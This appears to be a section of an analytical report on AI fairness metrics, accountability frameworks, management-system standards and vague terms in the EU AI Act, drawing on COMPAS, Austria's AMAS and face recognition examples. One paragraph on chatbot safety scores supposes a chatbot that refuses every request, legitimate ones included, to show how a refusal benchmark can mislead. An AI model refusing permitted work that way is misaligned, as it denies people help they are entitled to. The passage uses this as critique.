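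A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Many American school districts have rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching probably did not improve that much in a year, which suggests that the rating was unreliable.

A measure has construct validity if its result means what its users think it means. A reliable measure can lack this, as happened with software used in American health care. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and offer them extra care. Need is hard to measure, so many of the models predicted the cost of future care instead. Cost is a reliable measure because anyone who adds up the same bills gets the same total. But Black patients tended to have worse access to care, so the health system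 had spent less on them than on white patients with similar needs. In one model that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18 per cent of the patients selected for extra care were Black.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. They stress that it is always a matter of degree, so an assessor cannot judge it with a yes or no.

| Aspect | Question | Example of a problem |
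|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Clifford's jump from 6 to 96 |
| Content | Does the measure capture the whole concept and nothing else? | Arrests include innocent people and miss undetected crimes |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | A teacher with excellent reviews got a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Spending on care reflects access as well as need |
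| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers expect of the concept? | Income is a poor guide to the health of students from wealthy families |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers "teach to the test" to protect their scores |

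The problem with arrests affects every percentage in the COMPAS table. If police are quicker to arrest Black residents for the same conduct, the 51 per cent prevalence, the PPV and both error rates all partly reflect policing. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a paper on trade-offs between fairness criteria, cites objections by Bao and colleagues to using these data as a benchmark, including the lack of a reliable record of who actually reoffended. The paper still reports results on COMPAS, but only as a technical comparison with earlier work.

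The warehouse example has the same weakness. Half of group A may have quit because their supervisors bullied them. The software would predict the effects of bullying quite accurately, and the company would use those predictions to reject the people its supervisors were likely to bully. None of the four rates would reveal that bullying was the reason people quit.

Comparing one tool with another doesn't necessarily help. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS would probably agree with other models that also learn from arrests, and this agreement might look like confirmation even though they all made the same mistake.

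Researchers are still developing tests for particular aspects of validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies one to COMPAS to check whether its scores track something other than what they should. The test starts from the AUC, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups of people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. COMPAS scores separate defendants by race and by age almost as well as they separate those whom police later re-arrested from the rest. An auditor who looked only at the AUC for re-arrest would miss this. The finding alone can't establish whether the scores track the wrong thing, because age, race and re-arrest are related in the data for several reasons. The paper presents its method as a check on one aspect of validity, for use alongside others.

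Generative models make it harder to decide what to count. A false positive rate is calculated from yes-or-no predictions, but a chatbot that interviews applicants produces paragraphs. In 2024, Kowald and colleagues considered suitable metrics for the trustworthiness of generative AI particularly hard to find, though they mention a catalogue that Xia and colleagues designed for this. They left it to future research to adapt fairness metrics made for yes-or-no predictions.

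Safety scores for such a chatbot can mislead in the same way as health-care costs did. Suppose the vendor writes 500 prompts in which a recruiter tells the chatbot to find out whether an applicant is pregnant. The chatbot refuses 490 of them every time the vendor runs the test, so its score of 98 per cent is reliable. But the score is little evidence of whether the chatbot, without being told to, marks an applicant down after she mentions a career gap. A chatbot that refused every request, including legitimate ones, would score 100 per cent. If a competitor wrote similar prompts and got a similar score, the agreement would be weak evidence that either chatbot is safe.

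Fairness is a harder construct than health or safety because people disagree about what it is as well as how to measure it. Jacobs and Wallach use the COMPAS dispute as an example. Predictive parity and error rate balance correspond to different beliefs about what defendants are owed, so better statistics could not have shown which one was correct. Both criteria compare groups, so neither guarantees that similar individuals get similar treatment, which many people would consider central to fairness. Jacobs and Wallach object to conducting this argument in mathematics because that makes it harder for the people with the most at stake to follow.

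### Can anyone measure accountability?

Even if no metric can show that a tool is fair, a metric might still show that its owner is accountable. The accountability cube attempts to measure this along the dimensions of information, discussion and consequences. In *The Accountability Cube*, Brandsma and Schillemans (2013) demonstrated it on Dutch and Danish civil servants who contribute to European decisions.

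It makes sense to keep the dimensions of accountability separate. Brandsma's earlier study, *Accounting for input in comitology committees* (2010), examined the superiors of national officials who sit on "comitology" committees, which oversee how the European Commission implements EU law. These superiors could impose sanctions but rarely processed information about what the officials had done or discussed it with them. A researcher would therefore have found strong accountability by looking only at sanctions, but hardly any by looking only at discussion.

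Kowald and colleagues suggest how the dimensions could apply to AI. Information is plentiful if people know roughly how a system works, what its risks are and what obligations they have. Discussion is intensive if companies, experts, officials and the public exchange informed views, and if those who built or used the system have a real opportunity to explain themselves. Consequences should be effective and proportionate, and include redress for people the system has harmed.

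A hypothetical hospital group uses software to screen job applicants. Every year it publishes the software's error rates by age and sex, with a readable description of how the software works. Twice a year its managers meet staff representatives and answer their questions. Rejected applicants can complain to a panel, but the panel can only make recommendations, and the managers have ignored most of them. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, where 5 is a pass, an assessor might give the group 9 for information, 6 for discussion and 2 for consequences.

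| Weight of information, discussion and consequences | Overall score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.7 | Pass |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 6.7 | Pass |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 4.2 | Fail |

The hospital group behaves the same way in all three rows. Presumably, its managers would favour the second set of weights and a rejected applicant would favour the third. Kowald and colleagues suggest that discussion might deserve more priority in policymaking than inside a company. That seems reasonable, but someone still has to choose the weights, and that choice can decide the result.

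Averaging can also produce a pass when one score is zero. If the hospital group abolished its complaints panel and no other body could impose consequences, its last score would drop to 0, but with equal weights its average would be exactly 5, which is still a pass. Yet on Bovens's definition, an actor that cannot face consequences is not being held to account. Multiplying the three scores would avoid this, because one zero would make the product zero, but an assessor would then have to justify that formula too.

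The three separate scores are more useful than the total because they show the hospital group's board that its complaints panel is the weak point, which the overall score of 5.7 hides. An assessment can also reveal a weak point without any scores. *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability* (2018) reports the answers a financial institution gave to a set of questions about one of its algorithms and its own organisation. They showed that nobody there was responsible for making sure the algorithm worked as planned. The paper suggests that further work might quantify accountability, especially for audits, but a number seems unlikely to have added anything to that finding.

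### What a standard can still require

Metrics are still useful. ProPublica needed them to show who bore the errors of COMPAS, and Northpointe needed them to defend itself. The best reply to the objections above is that a standard can govern how companies choose, justify and report their metrics without fixing one number for everybody. The JRC proposes this approach for accuracy. Jacobs and Wallach supply much of what such a standard would need by asking developers to state which understanding of fairness they are measuring, and to spell out and test their assumptions before anyone uses the results.

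The warehouse software's vendor would have to explain why quitting within a year is a good reason to reject someone, and look into why people quit. It would also have to say whether it had aimed for equal PPVs or equal error rates, and why. Ideally it would commit to an answer before seeing the test results. A vendor that chooses afterwards can truthfully advertise that its flags are equally reliable in both groups and that it misses the same share of quitters in each, while leaving out the false positives.

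The most valuable requirement might be to publish four counts for each group: right flags, wrong flags, missed cases and correct passes. Anyone can use those counts to calculate the PPV, both error rates and the share flagged. That is why Northpointe's defenders could find their preferred figure in ProPublica's own table. An auditor can also check counts against the underlying records, which is easier than checking a claim that the software is fair.

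This approach has drawbacks. Jacobs and Wallach admit that testing validity can take a lot of time, and a small vendor may not have a social scientist to do it. A fixed number is also easier to enforce, because a company either meets it or doesn't.

The hardest decisions, such as how to weigh one kind of mistake against the other, would remain matters of judgement. Chouldechova cites estimates that in some criminal justice settings, missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone. If the only aim is to minimise that harm, a ratio of 2.6 means flagging anyone with a risk above about 28 per cent, while a ratio of 15 lowers the threshold to about 6 per cent. A standard can require a company to disclose the ratio it used, but people would still have to decide how many innocent people a court should detain to prevent one crime.

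Someone also has to decide how large a gap between groups is tolerable, and whether a proxy such as arrests or quitting is close enough to what it represents. Two honest vendors could comply with the same standard even if one equalised positive predictive value (PPV) across groups and the other equalised error rates. An employer could compare their published counts and buy the product it preferred. An applicant wrongly flagged by one of the products would still need a court or a regulator to decide whether that vendor's choice was lawful.

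## Can one standard fit different uses and sectors?

An error rate that is harmless in one use can be serious in another, as face recognition software shows. The software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. Its false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. Suppose a product has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. (This figure and those that follow from it are illustrative.)

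On a phone, the software makes one comparison each time somebody tries to unlock it, so a thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting in. If the police use the same software to compare a picture from a security camera with a database of a million photographs, they should expect about ten false matches.

| Use | Comparisons per attempt | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger tries to unlock a phone | 1 | 0.00001 |
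| A stranger tries to enter an office with 5,000 registered staff | 5,000 | 0.05 |
| The police search a million photographs | 1,000,000 | 10 |

If the person in the picture is in the database and the software finds him, about ten of the eleven people on the list are wrong matches. If he isn't in the database, everyone on the list is a wrong match. To average one false match per ten searches, the police would need a false match rate of 1 in 10 million. The vendor could make the software stricter, but it would then miss more true matches. A phone owner can type in a PIN if the software fails to recognise him, but a missed suspect may stay free.

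A standard could require vendors to report the number of false matches per search for a database of a stated size. Standardising how police use the results would be much harder. A detective may treat the eleven names as leads to check, or he may arrest the first person on the list.

### The portability trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) define the "portability trap" as reusing a solution designed for one social setting without understanding that it may mislead or do harm in another. They blame programmers' training, which teaches them to value code that works anywhere. Machine learning strengthens the habit because practitioners sort problems by the type of calculation. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all classification problems, so one algorithm appears to suit them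 all.

Some fairness researchers choose a single definition of fairness and treat it as a module for any model, and one well-regarded paper describes how to build a "fair wrapper" around any classifier. But different settings call for different definitions. When software screens CVs, a wrong rejection ends a candidate's chances, whereas wrongly passing a candidate gives the employer a little extra work at the interview. In criminal justice, a false alarm can keep someone locked up. Selbst and colleagues accept that readers may weigh these errors differently, but argue that the weights have to come from the setting because they cannot be derived from the mathematics.

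A legal test can lose some of its steps when it is turned into a metric and used in other sectors. Under a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80 per cent of another's is a warning sign. Computer scientists have turned this guideline into a formal measure of bias, which is easy to calculate for loans or parole as well. But the measure covers only the first step of the legal process. Under the law, the employer can then show that its test was related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can reply that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

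A guarantee about a tool can hold in one court and fail in another that uses the same software. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its risk scores, used with the recommended cut-offs, will keep racial disparities below a certain level. The guarantee depends on judges following the scores. If the judges in one courthouse mostly overrule the scores for defendants of one race, disparities there may exceed that level.

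This argument is a problem for a universal standard. By Selbst and colleagues' reasoning, a designer who takes full account of a court's judges, procedures and assumptions will produce a tool that suits only that court. However, they argue from concepts and examples and do not measure how often reused tools fail. They also do not claim that nothing can carry over from one setting to another. They want designers to focus on the process of design, including the people and institutions around a tool, rather than seek finished solutions. A standard might be able to regulate that process even if it cannot supply one definition of fairness.

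### Who is asking?

A new setting also changes who can demand an account and what they can do with it. Cech (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability*, offers a way to examine this, the Algorithmic Accountability Agency Framework. It builds on Bovens's actor and forum, and "agency" here means a person's practical ability to act. The framework divides accountability into four steps:

1. **Requesting information.** The forum must know that the system exists, find out whom to ask and be able to put its worry into a question.
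2. **Giving the account.** The actor needs the knowledge, time and permission to answer.
3. **Imposing consequences.** The forum must be able to judge the answer and do something about a bad one.
4. **Effecting change.** Somebody must be able to alter the system or the way people use it.

Cech adds the last step to Bovens's definition because the person who answers may have no power to change anything, which can make the process futile from the start. A failure at any step spoils the process.

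He applies the framework to AMAS, a system that Austria's public employment service built to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. AMAS put people into groups with high, medium or low chances, and those in the high and low groups had access to fewer kinds of support. It based its predictions on a fairly simple ratio, the share of earlier jobseekers with the same recorded characteristics who had found work. According to the documents, the system was about 85 per cent accurate, which for half a million jobseekers would mean roughly 75,000 wrong classifications a year. Accuracy also varied widely between groups, and was only 65 per cent for some young adults in Tyrol.

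Cech imagines a jobseeker, Mrs J, who has moved to Austria from Iran and just finished a master's degree in data science. She speaks English and has found several suitable vacancies that require no other language. AMAS doesn't record any of this in enough detail. It compares her with other women from outside the EU who live in a weak local labour market and want service jobs, and rates her chances as low.

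A data protection authority faces the same system from a very different position.

| Step | Mrs J | The data protection authority |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting information | Can question her caseworker, on whom she also depends for support | Can demand answers from the service's management |
| Giving the account | The caseworker has general stock answers but no explanation of this result | Management must show that the law permits the profiling |
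| Imposing consequences | Can ask the caseworker to record a different assessment, or complain | Can prohibit the system |
| Effecting change | At best, corrects her own file | Stops the system for everyone, unless a court disagrees |

Mrs J understands statistics, which gives her an advantage over most jobseekers, but her case still fails at the second step. The caseworker in Cech's scenario has 154 cases and little time for any of them. AMAS could produce short explanations of individual results, but not for about 58 per cent of jobseekers, including Mrs J. Internal guidance suggested that staff tell people who questioned their score, "This is not my personal assessment, but the result of a probability calculation." The caseworker can add her own assessment but cannot change the computer's. If only a tenth of the misclassified people went to arbitration, there would be 7,500 cases a year.

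The authority prohibited the system for lack of a legal basis, which Cech considers the only intervention that worked. To do this, it didn't need to find out why AMAS gave anyone a low score. But the ruling came in 2020, well over a year after pilot branches had started using AMAS, and the dispute was still in the courts when Cech finished his dissertation. A standard written around the regulator's questions might have produced a thorough legal file without helping Mrs J in her meeting.

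The affected user in Cech's other case is much better placed. The case concerns EnerCoach, software that Swiss towns use to track their energy and water use. Cech imagines a consultant who notices that a town's water rating has jumped from D to A in a year. She knows the subject, can check the data and can email support staff who want to keep her as a customer. The explanation might be that construction work had interrupted the water supply. EnerCoach now lets users attach notes to unusual figures, so a note could explain the jump before she has to ask.

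AMAS's explanations were short notes too. One stated that jobseekers had been employed only for "limited periods" in recent years, but omitted the cut-off, which was 75 per cent of the days in the previous four years. Both systems might meet a general requirement to include an explanation with results, although only one would give its users what they needed.

Cech's framework works in both settings, but only because it consists of questions. He deliberately leaves out scores because he doubts that anyone can rank such different systems on one scale.

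### The case for a common standard

A common standard could still help by giving sectors a shared vocabulary. A "positive" result is good news in a test for promising candidates but bad news in a test for people likely to quit. An auditor who moves from banks to hospitals has to relearn what each client means by "validation" or "incident". If companies used the same terms, a regulator could at least tell whether two of them had reported the same thing.

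A shared standard also lowers costs, mainly for companies that sell to many kinds of customer. A vendor may offer much the same language software to a hospital, a bank and a recruitment agency. If each followed an unrelated standard, the vendor would have to describe its training data, record its tests and train its staff in three different ways, instead of doing most of that work once. Customers could also compare products more easily if every vendor had to present its evidence in the same form.

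The best argument for a common standard is its coverage. Medicine and banking have long had their own regulators and detailed rules, but nobody licenses hiring software the way authorities approve a heart monitor. If every sector wrote its own AI standard, the sectors with experienced regulators would probably finish first, and job applicants like Mobley would wait longest. A common standard sets minimum requirements for neglected uses from the start and also covers products that belong to no obvious sector.

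Support for this comes from both a standards body and a consumer group. CEN-CENELEC expects harmonised standards to create legal certainty and turn regulation into "usable engineering practice", though a standards body is likely to favour standards. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

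### Regulating the process instead

Management-system standards try to avoid the portability trap by regulating how an organisation makes decisions, while leaving the decisions themselves to the organisation. The same procedure can then lead to a loose threshold for unlocking phones and a strict one for police searches.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Top management must adopt an AI policy, set objectives and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and, separately, their possible consequences for individuals and society. It must also carry out internal audits and correct any problems they find. An annex lists 38 controls, many of them tied to the lifecycle. Design controls include documenting what the system has to do. Development controls cover the origin and quality of data,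 design records and testing. Deployment controls cover release plans, monitoring, event logs and a way for outsiders to report harm. An organisation can leave out controls it considers unnecessary if it justifies this in a statement of applicability.

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) includes an October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which differs in places from the published version. The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements. According to a note in the draft, this departs from ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, which also covers customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a hiring tool that discriminates would be of poor quality even if employers were happy with it.

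A provider that follows the draft first identifies all the legal requirements for its systems and writes a strategy for meeting them. It then decides which stages of the lifecycle apply. The clauses on design and development deal with risks, data, testing and product documentation, and another covers environmental sustainability. Later clauses cover suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents.

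| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Organisations that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones |
| Main aim | Managing AI in line with the organisation's own policy and objectives | Complying with the AI Act |
| Design | Risk and impact assessments, documented requirements | List of legal requirements and a strategy for meeting them |
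| Development | Controls on data, design records and testing | Clauses on data, testing and product documentation |
| Deployment | Release plans, monitoring, logs, reports of harm | Monitoring after release, control of changes, serious incidents |
| Room for choice | May exclude controls with a justification | May choose how to meet each legal requirement |

Both standards therefore cover the lifecycle, but an organisation could satisfy the first and still break European law. The second has legal weight for quality management, but it is written for providers, so it would not apply to a police force that buys face recognition software unless the force had also become a provider.

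The draft of EN 18286 handles context mainly through a system's intended purpose, which includes the specific conditions in which people will use the system. Validation means confirming that the requirements are adequate for that purpose. CEN gives the example of a laboratory procedure for measuring nitrogen in water. A laboratory can also use the procedure on human blood serum, but only after validating it for serum. By the same logic, a vendor that has tested its face matcher on phones would need new tests, and probably a new threshold, before selling it to the police.

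This is a good but partial answer to the portability trap. It makes the vendor notice that the setting has changed, but it does not specify how many false matches per search are acceptable, and the draft leaves the vendor considerable freedom in how to find out. A provider can rely on harmonised standards, other standards or its own solution. In one of the draft's examples, a maker of fall detectors develops its own technical solution after studying the risks of that use. The draft says that checks on fundamental rights "can include" consulting the people whom a system may affect.

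### Do good procedures change anything?

An organisation could write excellent procedures without changing how it works. EN 18286 is too new for anyone to know whether organisations will do this. The draft defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, and the provider sets its own quality objectives. Those objectives have to serve the law, but where the law doesn't specify the required level, a provider might pass by meeting an easy target.

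AMAS's reported accuracy of 85 per cent exceeded the minimum of 75 per cent that the planners had asked for. Cech could not find out where that minimum came from, or why anyone thought it acceptable for a quarter of the classifications to be wrong. The developers also calculated their figures only from combinations of characteristics shared by at least ten cases, which left out the people about whom the system had the least data.

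The human safeguard was also weaker in practice than in policy. The employment service expected caseworkers to catch the system's mistakes but never explained in detail how, and overruling a classification required extra paperwork. The service finished its internal handbook in November 2019, about a year after the first pilot branches started using AMAS.

A management standard would probably have helped with some of this. Any competent internal audit should notice a missing handbook. The poor results for particular groups are harder to catch, because an auditor has to ask for results by group as well as the average. The draft of EN 18286 mentions tests in real-world conditions and reviews by independent experts as checks on risks to fundamental rights. Either might have exposed the problem in Tyrol, but the draft offers them as options.

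To find out whether EN 18286 changes outcomes, researchers would have to compare the errors of systems from companies that follow it and similar companies that don't. They would also need figures from before adoption, because well-run companies may be the first to volunteer. Such a study would be difficult for hiring software, since employers rarely learn which rejected applicants were suitable. Until someone does the study, a company's own files may be the main evidence that its management system works.

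### The quarrel over medical devices

Medicine already has rules written for particular products by people who know them, which a common standard lacks. Manufacturers in the EU must follow a regulation on medical devices or a similar one on laboratory tests, and they commonly use ISO 13485, a quality management standard for their industry. Most devices that contain AI now fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules as well.

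Medical device manufacturers complain that they have to prove much the same thing twice. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe says it wanted a "single, sector-specific compliance pathway", with the AI requirements built into the existing device rules. The European Parliament had proposed a similar change, but according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the compromise negotiators reached in May 2026 did not include it. Devices remain under both sets of rules, although MedTech Europe welcomed a delay of the AI requirements until 2 August 2028.

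Machinery manufacturers got the exemption that medical companies wanted. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reports that the deal exempted machinery from the direct application of the AI Act and let the Commission adopt further rules under the machinery legislation instead. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that this will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. That figure is a trade association's upper limit, not the normal cost of double regulation. MedTech Europe attributes the exemption to sustained pressure from Germany. If that is right, the boundary between common and sectoral rules partly reflects lobbying strength.

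Some of the duplication is avoidable without an exemption. The draft of EN 18286 does not require a separate quality management system, and a device manufacturer can add the new requirements to the processes it already has under ISO 13485. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also lets the Commission limit particular requirements of the AI Act for certain products where the sector's own law protects health, safety or fundamental rights equally well.

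Deciding what counts as equal protection will be the hard part. A manufacturer of software that detects skin cancer may have strong clinical evidence that it works for patients overall, and device rules are well suited to checking that. But if its trials included few people with dark skin, the average could hide a much higher rate of missed cancers among them. An official comparing the two laws would need to check whether the device rules would reliably reveal this. If they would, a second set of documents would add cost but little protection.

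Both sides want to avoid doing the same work twice, but they would divide the rules differently. A company that makes only heart monitors would find one set of medical rules simplest, while a software company with customers in ten industries would rather have one set of AI rules. For the patient, it matters little which document contains the requirement, as long as one of them does and somebody checks that it is met.

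### What has to be settled for each use

A common standard works best for requirements that mean the same in every setting. Anyone investigating a mistake, whether in a hospital or a recruitment office, needs to know when it happened, which version of the software was running and what the user did. The JRC suggests that standards define a minimum set of such items for every system's log. A common standard can also require a vendor to state its product's purpose, test it for that purpose and test it again before selling it for another. An auditor can check all of this without being an expert on medicine or policing.

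Other decisions need people who know how the system will be used. For police searches, somebody has to decide how many false matches are tolerable and what further evidence an officer needs before making an arrest. For hiring software, somebody has to decide how many unnecessary interviews an employer should accept to avoid one wrong rejection. Medicine has regulators with experience of such choices. If a sector has no such regulator and a common standard leaves these choices open, the vendor in practice makes them.

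The time allowed for an answer should also vary. Cech argues that accountability measured in months or years cannot prevent harm from systems that make decisions within seconds. A phone owner can enter a PIN immediately. Mrs J needed an answer during her meeting, while the caseworker could still change the assessment. Someone arrested because of a false match needs a person to check the match before he spends a night in a cell. A common standard can require that someone be available to check, but the deadline has to depend on how the system is used.

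## Which legal terms are vague, and who decides what they mean?

The AI Act's high-risk rules mostly describe what is required with adjectives rather than specific thresholds. The table lists one phrase from each of five articles, along with a question that the phrase leaves open for a maker of hiring software.

| Article | Phrase | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| 6, which systems are high-risk | "significant risk of harm" | Does software that summarises CVs influence recruiters enough to count? |
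| 9, risk management | "judged to be acceptable" | How many wrong rejections are acceptable, and to whom? |
| 10, data | "sufficiently representative" | How many applicants over sixty do the training data need? |
| 14, human oversight | "effectively overseen" | Is a recruiter with thirty seconds per file overseeing anything? |
| 15, accuracy | "appropriate level of accuracy" | Which metric should the provider use, and what score is enough? |

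Each of these phrases has some meaning. If a vendor trained a tool only on men's CVs and sold it for screening both sexes, the data would clearly not be representative. But nearly every real product falls somewhere between that case and a perfect dataset, where it is harder to decide whether the data is representative.

Article 6 helps determine whether the other four apply. A system for a use on the Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment, can be exempt from the strict rules if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider assesses this first and must document its reasons before release. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, national authorities should be able to ask for those reasons. A program that only converts CVs to a common layout has a good case for the exemption. One that summarises CVs is harder to classify, because an applicant could miss out on an interview if the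 summary leaves out a qualification. A tool that scores applicants will usually not qualify, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

Article 9 does not specify who does the judging. In practice the provider does, at least until an authority disagrees. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines "accuracy" in Article 15 broadly, as a system's capability to perform its intended task, and treats statistical accuracy as only one of several possible metrics. A provider therefore has to decide what to measure before it can decide what level is appropriate.

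### "Sufficiently representative" in numbers

Suppose a company develops software that detects a disease from medical scans, and tests it on a dataset of 10,000 people. Five per cent of them belong to an ethnic minority, the same share as in the population. In each group, 10 per cent are ill. The software's sensitivity, the share of ill people it finds, is 90 per cent in both groups.

| | Majority | Minority |
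|---|---|---|
| People | 9,500 | 500 |
| Ill | 950 | 50 |
| Ill, and the software found them | 855 | 45 |
| Ill, and the software missed them | 95 | 5 |
| Measured sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Margin of error | ±1.9 points | ±8.3 points |
| Plausible range | 88–92% | 82–98% |

The margins come from a common formula for 95 per cent confidence, in which s is the sensitivity and n is the number of ill people:

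margin = 1.96 × √[s × (1 − s) / n]

Healthy people don't count towards n, so the estimate for the minority rests on 50 patients, however large the whole dataset looks. (The formula is also rough for so few cases. A better one for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives a range of about 79 to 96 per cent.)

The company can make a respectable case that it complies. Its sample matches the population, which is what many people mean by "representative", and the measured sensitivity is identical in both groups. The word "sufficiently" also implies that perfection isn't required. Reducing the minority's margin of error to 2 points with a proportionate sample would take about 864 ill minority patients, and therefore roughly 173,000 people in total.

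An assessor could reject the dataset on equally good grounds. Article 10 also calls for the data to have "appropriate statistical properties", where applicable, for the groups on whom the system will be used. With these data, the plausible worst case is that the software misses 18 of every 100 ill people in the minority, compared with 12 in the majority. If the training data have the same composition, the model was also trained on very few examples of the disease in minority patients.

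Recruiting 2,000 minority patients instead of 500 would reduce the margin to about 4 points. But the minority would then make up 17 per cent of the dataset and 5 per cent of the population, so anyone who takes "representative" to mean "proportionate" would have to call this dataset less representative, even though it is more informative.

Further calculation cannot determine which margin is sufficient. An 8-point margin may be fine for a mild rash but looks reckless for a cancer that is fatal if missed, unless the alternative is no screening at all.

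Another vague term limits how much data the company can use. To calculate separate figures for the minority, it must know who belongs to it, and EU law gives data on ethnic origin special protection. Article 4a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only as far as "strictly necessary". They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company could collect too little data to be "sufficiently representative" or more than was "strictly necessary", and it has no number for either limit.

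### Why legislators write this way

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard economist and law professor Louis Kaplow, is the best-known economic analysis of the choice between precise rules and vague legal terms. Kaplow calls the vague terms "standards", by which he does not mean technical documents. He distinguishes the two mainly by when their meaning is decided. Legislators decide what a precise rule requires before people act, while a court or an authority decides much of what a vague term requires afterwards. A good rule takes more work to write because somebody has to study the problem first. A vague term takes less, but everyone who has to obey or apply it must then work out what it means.

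Whether a precise rule is worth its cost therefore depends partly on how many people face the same question. Say it would cost €3 million to research a sensible minimum number of patients for one type of scan, and that without such a rule each developer would spend €50,000 on advice. The rule saves money only if more than 60 developers need it. The AI Act covers medical devices, exam marking, border control and much else, and setting a separate number for every use would be far too expensive. But many vendors of hiring software face much the same questions, so Kaplow's reasoning suggests that hiring software deserves more precise rules than the Act contains.

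Technology also changes faster than legislation. The Act of 2024 listed banned practices, and within two years the European Union had to add "nudification" apps, which turn pictures of real people into nude images without their consent. The new ban also covers some systems that their makers did not intend for this purpose, if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the explanatory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the misuse or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, but "sufficiently" is vague too. The text does give examples, such as filters and training a model to refuse, and a compulsory list of filters would probably have been out of date within a few years.

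A third reason is political. Two parties who disagree about how much accuracy to demand can both vote for an "appropriate level" and hope that the courts will later side with them. It is hard to prove that this explains any particular phrase, but the 2026 amendment on safety components looks like a compromise. One new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but under the next, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

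The main objection to vague terms is that people should be able to know what the law requires before they act. A provider has to choose a dataset now, but an authority may find it insufficient years later. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or, for large companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The uncertainty also harms patients and job applicants, who can't tell whether they have a complaint worth pursuing.

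A precise number makes a legal requirement predictable, but the number can be wrong. A rule that every dataset must include 200 ill people from each group would block a useful test for a rare disease, and a company could satisfy it with 200 badly labelled scans. The objection that vague terms make a law unpredictable is strongest when the law leaves them unexplained until the day companies have to comply.

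Legislators can also reduce the problem of vague terms by requiring less. The Act originally required companies to work towards a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff. The 2026 version only requires them to take measures that support its development, and they need not guarantee any particular level. This makes it much easier to tell whether a company has complied.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, used an older vague term. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. American courts have applied reasonable care to drivers and doctors for generations, but rarely to training data. The law also contained a presumption in favour of companies that carried out listed tasks, such as impact assessments. It named ISO/IEC 42001, which already existed,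 as one benchmark for a deployer's risk management, while the EU was waiting for new standards. In August 2025, legislators postponed the duty from February to 30 June 2026. They expected to revise the law again, so the 2024 wording may not reflect what Colorado requires today.

### Guidelines, regulators and courts

The Commission can publish guidelines on how it interprets the Act. These carry weight with authorities but do not bind the courts. Under Article 6, the Commission had until 2 February 2026 to explain, with practical examples, which systems are high-risk, but it missed that date. When the European Union postponed the high-risk duties in July, it cited late guidance and late standards. It also set new deadlines for two other documents. Guidelines for makers of regulated products such as medical devices are due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after release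 is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

The Commission has a more direct role for general-purpose models. Companies whose models pose systemic risks must, among other duties, ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. They can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A company that uses neither the code nor a standard has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

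Regulators interpret vague terms whenever they investigate a product. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, so a dataset that satisfies officials in one country might not satisfy those in another. The European Union acknowledged this risk of "divergent interpretation" in its 2026 amendments. The same law makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. Two very similar interview chatbots could therefore have different supervisors if one vendor built its own model and the other bought one.

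The Court of Justice of the European Union ultimately decides what the Act means, but its rulings come slowly because somebody first has to bring a case that raises the question. A company choosing a dataset today can't wait for a ruling, so it depends heavily on the standards.

### How a harmonised standard gets its legal force

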